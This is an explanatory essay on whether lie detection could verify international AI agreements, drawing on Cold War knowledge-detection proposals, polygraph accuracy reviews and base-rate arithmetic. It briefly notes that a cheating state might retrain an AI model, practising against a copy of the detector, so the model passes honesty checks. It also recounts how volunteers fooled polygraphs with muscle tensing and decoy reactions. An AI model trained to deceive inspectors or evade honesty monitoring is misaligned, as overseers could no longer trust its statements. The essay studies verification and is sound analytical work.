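# Could reliable machine lie detection make international AI agreements verifiable?

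## What verification must establish, and what a lie detector could report

In an international AI agreement, two or more states accept limits on how they build or use artificial intelligence. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party is complying. Arms inspectors usually look for evidence in physical things such as missiles, reactors and stocks of chemicals. A lie detector, meaning any instrument or program that estimates whether a person or an AI system is lying, would let them use answers as evidence too. If inspectors could tell whether an official was honestly denying that the government runs a secret AI project, they might have fewer buildings to search.

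### What states might agree to limit

Many proposals start with the training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets out a draft treaty under which states would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. On the estimate used in the paper, the amount needed falls to about a third of its previous level each year, so a cap on computation alone would become less effective over time.

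States might also limit what they do with finished models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions bans on putting AI into nuclear systems or using it for AI research that could set off uncontrolled development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds agreements on how models behave, such as that a model will not help anyone violate a treaty.

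A state that keeps limits like these gives something up, and it stands to lose most if a rival secretly ignores them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. Cooperation can last if the game repeats and each player can detect and punish the other's defection. Verification lets states detect defection. It also deters cheating and gives an honest state a way to show that it is honest.

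How much proof of compliance a state wants depends on how dangerous it thinks a secret violation would be. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of how to verify it, as Harack and colleagues recount. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that think advanced AI could decide the balance of power will probably want more verification than they accepted for biological weapons.

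A state can open a declared data centre to inspectors and account for the people who work there, but the hardest thing to prove is that no other team exists somewhere else. Lie detection is appealing because a covert project (AI development that an agreement forbids and a party hides from inspectors) needs people to run it, and inspectors could ask people whether they know of one without first having to find the site. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists polygraphs and lie detection among 28 possible ways to check limits on research, and reasons that better lie detection would make interviews, meetings and public statements more credible.

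### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides the traditional definition of lying into four requirements: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

This does not require the statement to be false. The encyclopedia cites a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied, even though what he said was true. Someone who mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and says so, is making a sincere error rather than lying.

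Even a flawless lie detector can show only whether speakers believe what they say, which does not establish that a state is complying with a treaty. If a science minister swears that the country has no covert project and passes the test, either there is no project or the minister doesn't know about it.

A witness who refuses to answer has not lied either, since there is no statement to test. Inspectors may find the refusal suspicious, but officials have many lawful reasons not to discuss secret work. A witness can also mislead by telling the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that the former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. An official asked about secret training runs might likewise reply, truthfully, that the national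 laboratory shut down its largest computer last spring.

Some writers would call all of this lying. The psychologist Paul Ekman, for example, counts withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. The narrower definition is more useful for treaty questioning because it separates false statements from the silence and evasion a clever witness would turn to. An instrument that catches false statements may miss both, so inspectors would need tightly worded questions and plain yes-or-no answers.

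If a president sincerely says in March that the country will not resume training, then changes their mind and resumes in October, the March statement was not a lie. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that rest solely on declared beliefs or intentions, arguing that such declarations can help build norms but are not verifiable claims. A working lie detector would weaken that objection by providing evidence of what the president intended in March, but it would provide no evidence of what the president would do in October.

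### Hidden facts and breakable promises

Political scientists have names for the two difficulties here. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off, and gave essentially two answers.

One problem is private information, which is what one state knows about its own capabilities or intentions and a rival does not. For example, a government might keep 50,000 AI chips in an undeclared bunker and say that it has none. The rival cannot tell whether this is true, and the government has a strong incentive to keep lying.

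Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself to keep a promise, even a sincere one, if it will later gain by breaking it. A government may intend to stay under a training limit, then find two years later that a new algorithm would give it a decisive lead if it broke the limit just once.

A truth test could help directly with the bunker, but much less with the temptation two years away, because on the day of the test there is nothing yet to detect. How useful lie detection would be therefore depends on which difficulty matters more for AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both, and especially the commitment problem, add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. If the commitment problem is indeed the larger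 of the two, lie detection helps most with the smaller one.

### How often a detector errs

Any real lie detector makes errors, and three quantities determine how often. Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of truthful answers that it flags as lies. The base rate is the share of the people or answers tested that are deceptive. A better instrument can raise sensitivity and lower the false positive rate, but the base rate depends on whom the inspectors question.

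According to Scher, there are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who matter to frontier AI. Suppose inspectors question 20,000 people, of whom 20 know about a covert project and deny it, a base rate of one in a thousand. Suppose also, using invented figures for illustration, that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would flag 18 of the 20 liars but also 999 honest people, so fewer than one in fifty of the people it flagged would be lying.

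The test is even less useful for judging the state than for judging individuals. It would flag about 1,000 people in a country with no covert project, and 1,017 in the country that is cheating. Chance alone would typically shift the total by about 30, so the count barely distinguishes a guilty state from an innocent one. But if a tip narrowed the field to 100 people, including all 20 liars, the same detector would flag 18 liars and 4 honest people, and about four in five flags would be correct.

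The designers could reduce false accusations by raising the detector's threshold for reporting a lie, but it would then miss more real lies. *Verification* (Krass, 1985), a study of the arms control record since the Second World War, describes this trade-off as unavoidable, because preventing false alarms at any stage means raising the threshold at which real violations register.

Krass also describes the stages of handling evidence. Monitors gather, process and analyse data, then try to identify whether an event is a violation, usually ending with a probability. Decision makers then make a political judgement about how much the event matters and choose a response. A lie detector's result enters near the beginning of this sequence, as a probability about one person's answer. It may still be useful, since even weak or unreliable signals could, as Scher points out, prompt further investigation.

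### Human witnesses and AI witnesses

"Machine lie detection" covers two different uses. Inspectors might test people, such as researchers, officials or perhaps a head of government, possibly with an AI program that analyses a face or a voice. Or they might test whether an AI system's own statements are honest, for example when they ask whether it has worked on forbidden research or would carry out an order to break the treaty.

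The difference matters because the knowledge inspectors want may be moving from people to machines. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A covert project might then have very few human witnesses. AI systems are also very easy to copy and much harder to find than researchers. But Scher notes that monitoring them intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

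Lie detection also uses different evidence for people and AI systems. An instrument testing a person has to rely on signs in the body, voice or behaviour, whereas an inspector with enough access to an AI system can read the internal numbers that produce its answer. There is a further dispute about whether AI systems have the beliefs and intentions that the definition of a lie requires, which does not arise with people.

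### Five conditions for a useful answer

An answer given under a lie detector helps verification only if five conditions all hold, whether the witness is a person or an AI system.

1. The witness knows the facts. An interview is useful, Harack and colleagues observe, only if the people in it have the relevant knowledge and want to reveal it. A lie detector works on the wanting, as do the neutral meeting places and safety guarantees that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends for interviews. None of them can supply the knowledge. The host state has a good deal of control over who knows what, and it can try to confine a covert project to a small, loyal group while inspectors meet people who have honestly never heard of it.

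2. The detector works on someone prepared for it. Wasil and colleagues assume throughout that one party is actively hiding its violations, and Harack and colleagues plan for a state that will cheat whenever it can get away with it. Such a state could coach its witnesses for months, or retrain an AI model, perhaps with a copy of the instrument to practise on. Accuracy figures from unprepared volunteers do not settle how the detector would perform on the witnesses who matter.

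3. Both sides trust the instrument. The state asking the questions has to believe that the host has not tampered with the detector so that liars pass. The host has to believe that the inspectors have not rigged it to accuse honest witnesses, or to collect something else on the side. Harack and colleagues discuss the same worry about software for testing AI models, under the old question "Who watches the watchers?" Without trust on both sides, a failed test starts a quarrel about the machine, and the suspected violation drops out of sight.

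4. The questioning does not expose secrets the host will not give up. Verification requires openness, and openness can make a state less secure; Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Someone senior enough to know about a covert AI project may well know about weapons and intelligence operations too. A more accurate detector sharpens the problem, because a false denial then gives away nearly as much as a confession. A government that fears for those secrets will refuse the interviews, and then the quality of the detector makes no difference.

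5. The answer comes early enough to act on. Wasil and colleagues want a warning to arrive before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. In nuclear verification the relevant quantity is breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon, and it affects how often inspectors have to check. If breakout to a forbidden AI system took six months, a yearly interview could be perfectly accurate and still come too late. The other parties also need time to argue over what the result means and to agree on a response.

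## The Cold War proposal to inspect people instead of sites

In January 1956 Lewis Bohn proposed that arms inspectors use lie detectors, in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. A government can hide a bomb or a laboratory, but it cannot run a secret weapons programme without telling somebody, so Bohn wanted inspectors to question the people most likely to know of a violation and judge whether they were lying when they denied it. He first called this "psychological inspection" and later "knowledge detection". His proposal is the closest precedent for using lie detection in an AI agreement, and the people who discussed it ran into many of the same problems.

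### A deadlock over inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about disarmament since 1945, mostly about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. *Arms Inspection*, a pamphlet on the dispute, reduces the two positions to "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control." Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer on the President's Science Advisory Committee, explained the fears behind them in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. Moscow thought foreign inspectors would be spies, so it wanted a good deal of disarmament before it let many of them in. Western governments feared a surprise attack by a hidden missile force, so they wanted nearly perfect inspection before they gave anything up.

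Even with full access to Soviet sites, inspectors would have struggled to detect two things. The first, according to Bernard Feld, a physicist who wrote the chapter on inspection techniques in the same issue, was the bombs a state had already made. By the estimates Feld had heard, if an agreement had taken effect in 1960, the Soviet Union could have hidden enough fissile material for 50 to 500 large thermonuclear bombs, with little chance of later discovery. The second was research that might produce a decisive new weapon, because inspectors cannot know in advance what to look for.

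Both problems have close equivalents in AI, where a state might hide chips before an agreement starts or develop better algorithms in secret. Feld thought that methods relying on people were most promising for detecting secret research, and might also help find hidden weapons. Wiesner hoped they would considerably narrow the range of 50 to 500 bombs, but said it was too early to count on that.

### From psychological inspection to knowledge detection

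Feld credited Bohn's memorandum with the first systematic appraisal of such methods. Four years later, Bohn published a longer version as RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960), which proposes looking for violations "in people, not in places". He meant people at various levels who knew about a violation, and he thought the approach could cover many kinds of weapons limits. He presented it as a supplement to physical inspection. By 1961 he had moved to the aerospace company Lockheed and was calling the approach "knowledge detection". His *Whose Nuclear Test* (1963) applied non-physical inspection to a ban on nuclear testing.

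*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study, also proposed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would help uncover their own government's violations. One contributor studied public attitudes in several countries to see whether people might feel enough loyalty to the wider world to do this. Melman argued that inspectors should combine several methods so that one can catch what another misses. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that inspectors could monitor a test ban with much simpler equipment if they relied more on human sources.

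Lie detectors are meant for witnesses who, unlike citizens who report violations, don't want to help. Feld listed polygraphs alongside depth interviews, drugs and hypnosis as ways to get information from key people, and thought they deserved study "if only because so little is known". He added that constitutions and the ordinary rules of civilised conduct would limit their use. He also suggested a census of specialists, which might help inspectors notice that a large group of scientists had disappeared from normal work. But it could miss students who went straight from university into a secret laboratory, since nobody in their field would have heard of them.

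### Gerard's truth detection for statesmen

Ralph Gerard, a neurophysiologist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know whether leaders meant what they said, while Bohn wanted to know what a state was doing. *To prevent another world war* (Gerard, 1961) proposed that all the key people who speak officially for a country should do so under "truth detection", both in private negotiations and in public speeches. Technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations would run the test. Gerard also described the test as an opportunity for statesmen, who could volunteer to take it when they wanted the world to believe a statement.

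Using the other side's technicians deals with half of the problem of trust. If Soviet technicians tested an American president and reported that he was sincere, Moscow would have little reason to suspect that Washington had fixed the result. But the president would have to trust the technicians not to call an honest statement a lie, which they might do to embarrass him. A UN team could reduce this risk if both governments trusted the UN. Also, once a leader has volunteered to be tested on one statement, people will wonder why he does not volunteer for the next. Even a leader who passes the test may later break a promise he made honestly.

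### How knowledge detection would work

The fullest assessment of Bohn's idea is in *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), by Jesse Orlansky, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did studies for the Pentagon. The report is mainly about how well the polygraph worked in the military's security screening and criminal investigations, but one section covers arms control. Orlansky finished the secret version in July 1962, and the Defense Department released it in May 1964 with some passages removed.

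He began with the deadlock over inspections. The United States could accept an arms agreement only if it had reliable assurance that the Soviet Union was not cheating, which meant physically inspecting missiles, fissile material, factories and test sites. Past negotiations gave little reason to think that Moscow would ever allow enough of this. Knowledge detection might get around this problem because inspectors would need access only to certain people and would not necessarily have to travel all over the country.

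These people would be the scientists, military officers and politicians whose jobs would give them knowledge of troop movements, new weapons or nuclear tests. Orlansky thought most of them could be identified. The agreement would let inspectors regularly question some proportion of them, probably chosen at random. Random selection would prevent the host country from sending only its most reliable witnesses, so to protect a secret it would have to prepare everyone the inspectors might pick.

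A suspicious result would tell inspectors where to look, but it would not count as proof of a violation. Suppose several missile engineers all reacted strongly to a question about undeclared production at a plant in the Urals. The inspectors would then ask to visit the plant, and what they found there would be the evidence. Orlansky reasoned that the parties could therefore make fewer physical inspections and remain just as confident that everyone was complying.

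He also thought that questioning people might reveal things that no physical inspection could. Officials who have decided to resume testing next year know about the decision, but it leaves very little for a camera or seismometer to detect. Those involved would also know about a new type of weapon that existing sensors cannot recognise, or a test too small and remote for them to register. Sensors have to be in the right place, he pointed out, whereas "knowledge is pervasive and is not bound by time or place". This is the strongest part of the case for knowledge detection, and it applies even better to AI research than to missiles, which at least need factories and launchers.

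### Could more interviews make up for a poor detector?

Orlansky did not think knowledge detection needed a very accurate instrument. Greater accuracy would be desirable, but the actual figure was "not critical", since it would mainly affect how many people the inspectors had to question to reach a given level of confidence. He conceded that accuracy would set an upper limit on the method's value.

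Orlansky's reason was that inspectors have an easier task than the police. A murder suspect's test result has to be right about that one person, whereas an arms inspector is looking for leads, which become significant when several people react the same way. He imagined something like a mass survey, in which examiners would put standard questions, perhaps played from a tape, to whole groups at once while computers processed the results.

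This reasoning works for errors that vary from one witness to another. Some honest people will look deceptive because they are tired, embarrassed or dislike the examiner, but such errors tend to average out over many interviews. More interviews won't correct errors that all the witnesses share, which can happen if the test works badly on people from their country or if they have all had the same training in how to beat it. The inspectors may also run out of useful people to question.

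### The objections

Orlansky raised most of the serious objections himself. A polygraph records physical reactions such as changes in breathing, blood pressure and the electrical resistance of the skin, and an examiner guesses what caused them. The method therefore works only if witnesses react differently when they lie. Orlansky called it a formidable question whether this would hold across cultures, and whether a leader who misled foreigners for the good of the country would show any sign of it. A Soviet general who believed it was his duty to deceive American inspectors might feel no guilt. He might still fear getting caught, but nobody knew whether that fear would give him away.

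A government could also keep its best-known scientists and politicians ignorant of a secret project so that they would not need to lie. Inspectors would then have to find the people who did know, and the least famous of them might be the hardest to identify.

Orlansky then asked whether a person could learn to beat the test. He relied mainly on the preliminary results of a small experiment by Joseph Kubis, a psychologist at Fordham University. Each of 20 volunteers chose a numbered card, and an examiner tried to work out the number from the polygraph record. Examiners were right about 75–80% of the time when the volunteers had no special instructions. Accuracy fell to 10–20% when volunteers secretly tensed their muscles at some of the questions, and to 15–25% when they thought about something exciting. Trying to keep a blank mind made no difference.

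Volunteers could also deliberately react to a decoy number, and the examiner chose the decoy in 55 to 70% of cases. If a state could teach its witnesses to do this, it could send inspectors to the wrong factory. Guessing a card is very different from questioning a general, and Orlansky noted that an alert examiner might have noticed the trick. But the volunteers had received only simple instructions, and a government could train its witnesses far more thoroughly.

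Orlansky worried less about drugs. A tranquilliser dampens all of a person's reactions, which makes the record unusually flat, and a suspicious examiner can wait for the drug to wear off and repeat the test. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could hypnotise an agent to pass. He expected training to lead to a race in which examiners added new measurements and their opponents learned to control those too. The Soviet Union was well placed to compete, because its scientists had been studying the body's reactions since Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, and Orlansky judged them at least equal to the Americans in lie detection technology.

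The last objection was political. Orlansky found no evidence that Moscow would like this kind of inspection any better than physical inspection, and the little evidence he could cite suggested it would not. In connection with the trial of Francis Gary Powers, the American pilot whose U-2 spy plane came down in the Soviet Union in 1960, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court said that lie detectors and brainwashing were loathsome to Soviet legal ideals. Orlansky doubted his sincerity, at least about the brainwashing. But Moscow would have had good reason to refuse anyway, since the proposal would have let American examiners question its senior weapons scientists repeatedly.

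### What 200,000 tests had shown

Orlansky's main finding was that he could not obtain statistically acceptable data on how often polygraph results were right, even though military and security agencies had carried out about 200,000 examinations over the previous ten years, mostly to screen people for sensitive jobs.

He had tried hard to find some. In nine visits to five government organisations, officials told him that other evidence had confirmed about 95 to 97% of their judgements. None of them offered him records, and two of the organisations appeared to keep no performance data. Errors were also difficult to discover because an agency that thought an applicant was lying would normally reject the person without investigating further, so it never learned whether the examiner had made a mistake.

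The available figures were hard to interpret. The Army's military police had records of 4,622 examinations, and examiners had seen signs of deception in 1,302 of them. Nobody substantiated the suspicion in more than a quarter of those cases. Many of the others ended in a confession, but Orlansky pointed out that it is rarely clear whether an examiner reached a judgement before or after the person confessed. Only 117 of the examinations concerned security, the kind most relevant to a treaty, and the Army had not reported their results separately.

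One private research organisation that worked for the military had tested its staff twice a year. Over eight years, 4,573 examinations led to 27 reports to the security office, and seven people lost their jobs. The other 20 kept their jobs and clearances, though this does not prove that they were all honest. When few people have anything serious to hide, large-scale questioning is likely to produce mostly reports that do not lead to dismissal.

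Orlansky still believed that the polygraph "works", but he complained that nobody could tell how much of its success came from the machine and how much from a skilled interviewer. He recommended spending about $500,000 a year on research, roughly five times the existing amount, including studies of how culture and politics might affect the polygraph's use in arms control. Kubis had hoped to stage a leak of classified information, which would have been much closer to real life than guessing cards. This proved impracticable, so he instead asked people to deny that they knew certain classified facts.

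### Why the idea lapsed

Part of the explanation is that two developments made knowledge detection less necessary, though neither solved the problems that had interested Bohn. The United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960, and in August 1963 it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union. After that, governments relied more and more on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, used to monitor other states from outside their territory.

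The satellites left large gaps in American intelligence. In August 1962 the Inspection Study Group, a US government panel, sent the White House a secret report on what the United States could check without Soviet cooperation. American intelligence could probably verify Soviet declarations about strategic aircraft, fixed missile sites, airfields, large warships and missile submarines. It could not reliably verify how many missiles the Soviet Union had, or its mobile launchers. Moscow could therefore have hidden spare missiles in a warehouse, which is the sort of secret that knowledge detection was meant to uncover.

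The test ban also left a gap, because it prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground. The official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that a complete ban was impossible in 1963 because the two sides could not agree on how to verify the underground part. Inspectors could detect an underground explosion only by its seismic waves, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, reported considerable advances in detection since 1961, but they did not come soon enough to settle the disagreement.

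Negotiators later did something similar with missiles. The Inspection Study Group had suggested that any agreement should cover fixed launch sites, because the United States could check those with much more confidence than the missiles themselves. In 1972 the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic offensive weapons limited launchers and relied on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification. Finding a limit that can be checked this way may be harder for AI research, which has no obvious equivalent of a missile silo.

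Satellites also had two practical advantages over interviews. They did not require the Soviet government to hand over its scientists for questioning, and the military was already paying for satellites. *The technology of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that arms control uses the same instruments as military intelligence and has benefited from that spending mostly by accident. American agencies also used the polygraph heavily, but they supported little research on it. Most of that research went into better equipment, such as a ten-pound portable model, and very little into testing the method's accuracy.

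The Orlansky report suggests that the idea would have struggled even without satellites. By the summer of 1962 its supporters could not say how accurate the test was, Kubis's volunteers had misled their examiners after only simple instructions, and there was no sign that Moscow would agree to it. These problems seem to explain the proposal's failure better than a lack of need does, because the need remained. In a later monograph on verification, the US Air Force colonel Richard Shearer still found the existing means inadequate and recommended another attempt at on-site inspection.

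Arms control experts still gave some attention to non-physical inspection. *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a Canadian government catalogue of 296 proposals, has a 12-page chapter on it, compared with 74 pages on remote sensors and 52 on seismic sensors. According to the introduction, the chapter covers proposals that appeal to citizens to report, as a matter of conscience, violations by their own governments. These proposals are much closer to Melman's inspection by the people than to Bohn's lie detectors.

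## Polygraph screening of government employees

American agencies kept using the polygraph after 1962, even though Orlansky had been unable to determine its accuracy. Federal examiners gave about 23,000 tests in 1982, up from 7,000 in 1973, and almost half of the 1982 tests took place at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Researchers have since learned much more about the test's errors. The US government has also tested thousands of police officers from other countries with their governments' permission, which is probably the closest anyone has come to the questioning that Bohn proposed.

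### How the test works

A polygraph measures breathing with tubes around the chest and abdomen, blood pressure and pulse with a cuff on the upper arm, and sweating with electrodes on the fingertips. A session usually takes one to three hours, and most of it is conversation. The examiner goes over the questions beforehand and tries to convince the person that the machine will detect any lie, which should reassure honest people and worry liars. Each run of questions lasts only a few minutes, and the examiner repeats it several times.

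No known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie. Someone's heart may beat faster because they are lying or because they fear the examiner will think they are. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions.

In a comparison-question test, an examiner investigating the theft of $750 from an office might ask "Did you take the $750?" and also "Have you ever stolen anything in your life?" Most people feel uneasy answering no to the broader question. In theory, an innocent person will worry more about that one, while the thief will worry more about the $750. If the $750 question consistently produces the stronger reaction, the examiner infers that the person is lying. But an innocent person who could lose their job over the $750 may also find that question more frightening.

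A concealed-information test looks for signs that someone recognises a detail only the culprit would know. Suppose the police know that the money was in a blue envelope and have kept this secret. The examiner reads out five colours, and the thief should react most strongly to blue. An innocent person has a one in five chance of doing so. With six such details, an innocent person has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer every time.

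Treaty inspectors could use this method only if they already knew something about a secret AI project, such as its code name. They could then read an official a list of names and see whether the official reacted differently to the real one, but this would risk revealing what they knew. Inspectors without a lead would have to ask something like "Do you know of any undeclared training run?" and compare the official's reaction with reactions to other questions.

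### What two official reviews found

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs much more widely to screen employees with access to highly classified information. A congressional committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, to assess the science. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), the resulting report, analysed 24 studies that met the office's minimum standards. Some used records from real criminal investigations, and others simulated a crime, usually with college students.

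Examiners correctly identified from about 35% to 100% of the guilty people, depending on the study. Six earlier reviews of the research had reported average accuracies between 64% and 98%. The office concluded that polygraph tests in criminal investigations did better than chance but made a significant number of errors. It found only four studies directly relevant to security screening, all with serious limitations, and judged that they did not establish that screening worked.

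Twenty years later, a committee of scientists reached similar conclusions in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee based its estimates on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A score of 0.86 therefore does not mean that 86% of results are correct.

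The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations and had a median score of 0.86. Seven datasets from real investigations, covering 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89. Concealed-information tests scored slightly higher than comparison-question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between studies. Among those that wrongly flagged about 10% of honest people, the share of deceptive people detected ranged from 43% to 100%.

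The National Research Council thought that even these figures were probably too high. Laboratory volunteers lie about something simple that has just happened, face no serious consequences, and have had no training in beating the test. Studies of real cases have a different problem, because they often rely on confessions to establish guilt. A guilty person who fails the test may confess under pressure, and the study then counts the result as correct. A guilty person who passes will probably go home without confessing, so the mistake may never enter the data.

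Screening is even harder, because the examiner does not know what the person might be hiding. An employee who once told a spouse too much about work may not know how to answer when asked about ever having revealed classified information. Two people who have done the same trivial thing might interpret the question differently and react quite differently. The National Research Council also found that agencies were not collecting data in a form that could be used to measure the accuracy of their screening. Orlansky had made a similar complaint four decades earlier.

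### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what this means for screening, the National Research Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test that scored 0.90. The Council thought polygraph screening could not score that high. The table gives the expected results for a suspicious threshold, which catches most spies, and a lenient one, which avoids most false accusations. The chances in the last two rows follow from the Council's numbers.

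| | Suspicious threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why nearly everyone who fails is innocent:

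P(spy, given a fail) = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

At the suspicious threshold, 80% of spies and about 16% of loyal employees fail the polygraph. With a base rate of one spy per thousand employees, the probability that an employee who fails is a spy is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.16), or about 0.5%. The probability is this low because loyal employees outnumber spies 999 to one, even though a spy is five times as likely to fail.

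If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, spies would have to fail the test more than 999 times as often as loyal employees for a failure to mean that someone is probably a spy. Even a test that caught every spy would have to wrongly flag no more than about one loyal employee in 1,000. A lie detector would need to be roughly this accurate before inspectors could treat one failed test as serious evidence against someone they had picked at random.

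The lenient threshold produces far fewer false accusations, but passing only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 before the test to 1 in 1,245 after a pass.

Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for rare diseases, and they usually give people who test positive a second, more accurate test. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up. It recommended that agencies, if they screened at all, treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for punishment. Overall, it concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify federal agencies relying on them for screening.

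The Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted the study, cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies were less receptive to the Council's advice. In 2019, for example, the Drug Enforcement Administration decided to stop hiring special agents who failed a polygraph, partly to match the practice of 27 other federal agencies.

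### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and went on spying until his arrest in 1994. Investigators found him mainly by noticing that he had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Ana Montes, a leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed a polygraph test in 1994 while working for Cuban intelligence. She kept her access to secrets until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

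Two famous cases show that people with a great deal to hide can pass, even more than once, and that the agency may then leave them in place for years. A treaty test would have to catch people like them. The cases don't show how often spies pass, since nobody knows how many the polygraph has caught or frightened off. The National Research Council took seriously the threat of countermeasures like those Kubis's volunteers used, but could not establish whether a well-trained examiner would notice them.

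In 2026, the Pentagon polygraphed several dozen people, including some of the country's most senior officers, after news organisations published classified details about American weapons stockpiles. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) put the number of Joint Staff members tested at about 50. Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026).

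If the Pentagon tested 50 people and its examiners were about as accurate as the National Research Council's hypothetical test, around eight innocent officers would have failed at the suspicious threshold. The fact that nobody failed suggests a threshold closer to the lenient one. At that threshold, the chance that nobody fails is 82% if all 50 are innocent and 66% if one of them is the leaker, so the result is only slightly more likely if the leaker is somewhere else. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to make a similar complaint, that the tests can appear to offer more certainty than they do.

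### Deterrence and confessions

People who defend polygraph screening often argue that it works even if the charts are unreliable. Employees who expect a test may behave better, some spies may never apply, and people confess during the interview. In a 1980 survey, a committee of the US intelligence agencies judged the polygraph their most productive method of background investigation. The Office of Technology Assessment did not dispute that the polygraph might be useful, but noted that its usefulness is a separate question from whether it can detect lies.

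There is good evidence that people make admissions during polygraph examinations. *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Polygraphs* (2024), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, found that between 2019 and 2023 the DEA hired 113 applicants who had passed the polygraph but had disclosed something potentially disqualifying during it, such as drug use, crimes or careless handling of classified information. Their charts had shown no sign of deception, so anything the agency learned about them from the examination came from the conversation.

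The polygraph may be useful mainly because people believe it works. Psychologists have experimented with inert equipment that volunteers think is a polygraph, and the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real one. If so, a detector doesn't need to be accurate to be useful, as long as the people taking the test think it is.

This would probably not help much against a rival state. An applicant who admits to past drug use may still get the job, as those 113 did. An engineer who tells a foreign inspector about a secret state project betrays that state and could go to prison, so the engineer has more to fear from confessing than from failing the test. The inspectors could offer asylum, but the host government would probably regard that as recruiting spies.

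Deterrence also depends on how accurate the other government believes the test is, and it can ask its own scientists. It might still hesitate to start a secret project if hundreds of people would know about it and any of them might confess under pressure in an interview. But it would then fear confessions more than the machine, and ordinary interviews would also create some of that fear.

The Office of Technology Assessment observed that an accurate polygraph test needs the person's voluntary cooperation, and reasoned that penalties for refusing could produce more invalid or inconclusive results. Witnesses whose government ordered them to attend testing under an AI agreement would be in much the same position.

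The other risk is false confidence. The National Research Council feared that officials who trusted the polygraph would relax other security measures once everyone had passed. Orlansky had hoped that knowledge detection would let the parties make fewer physical inspections, which is safe only if passing the test is good evidence of honesty.

### American examiners and foreign police

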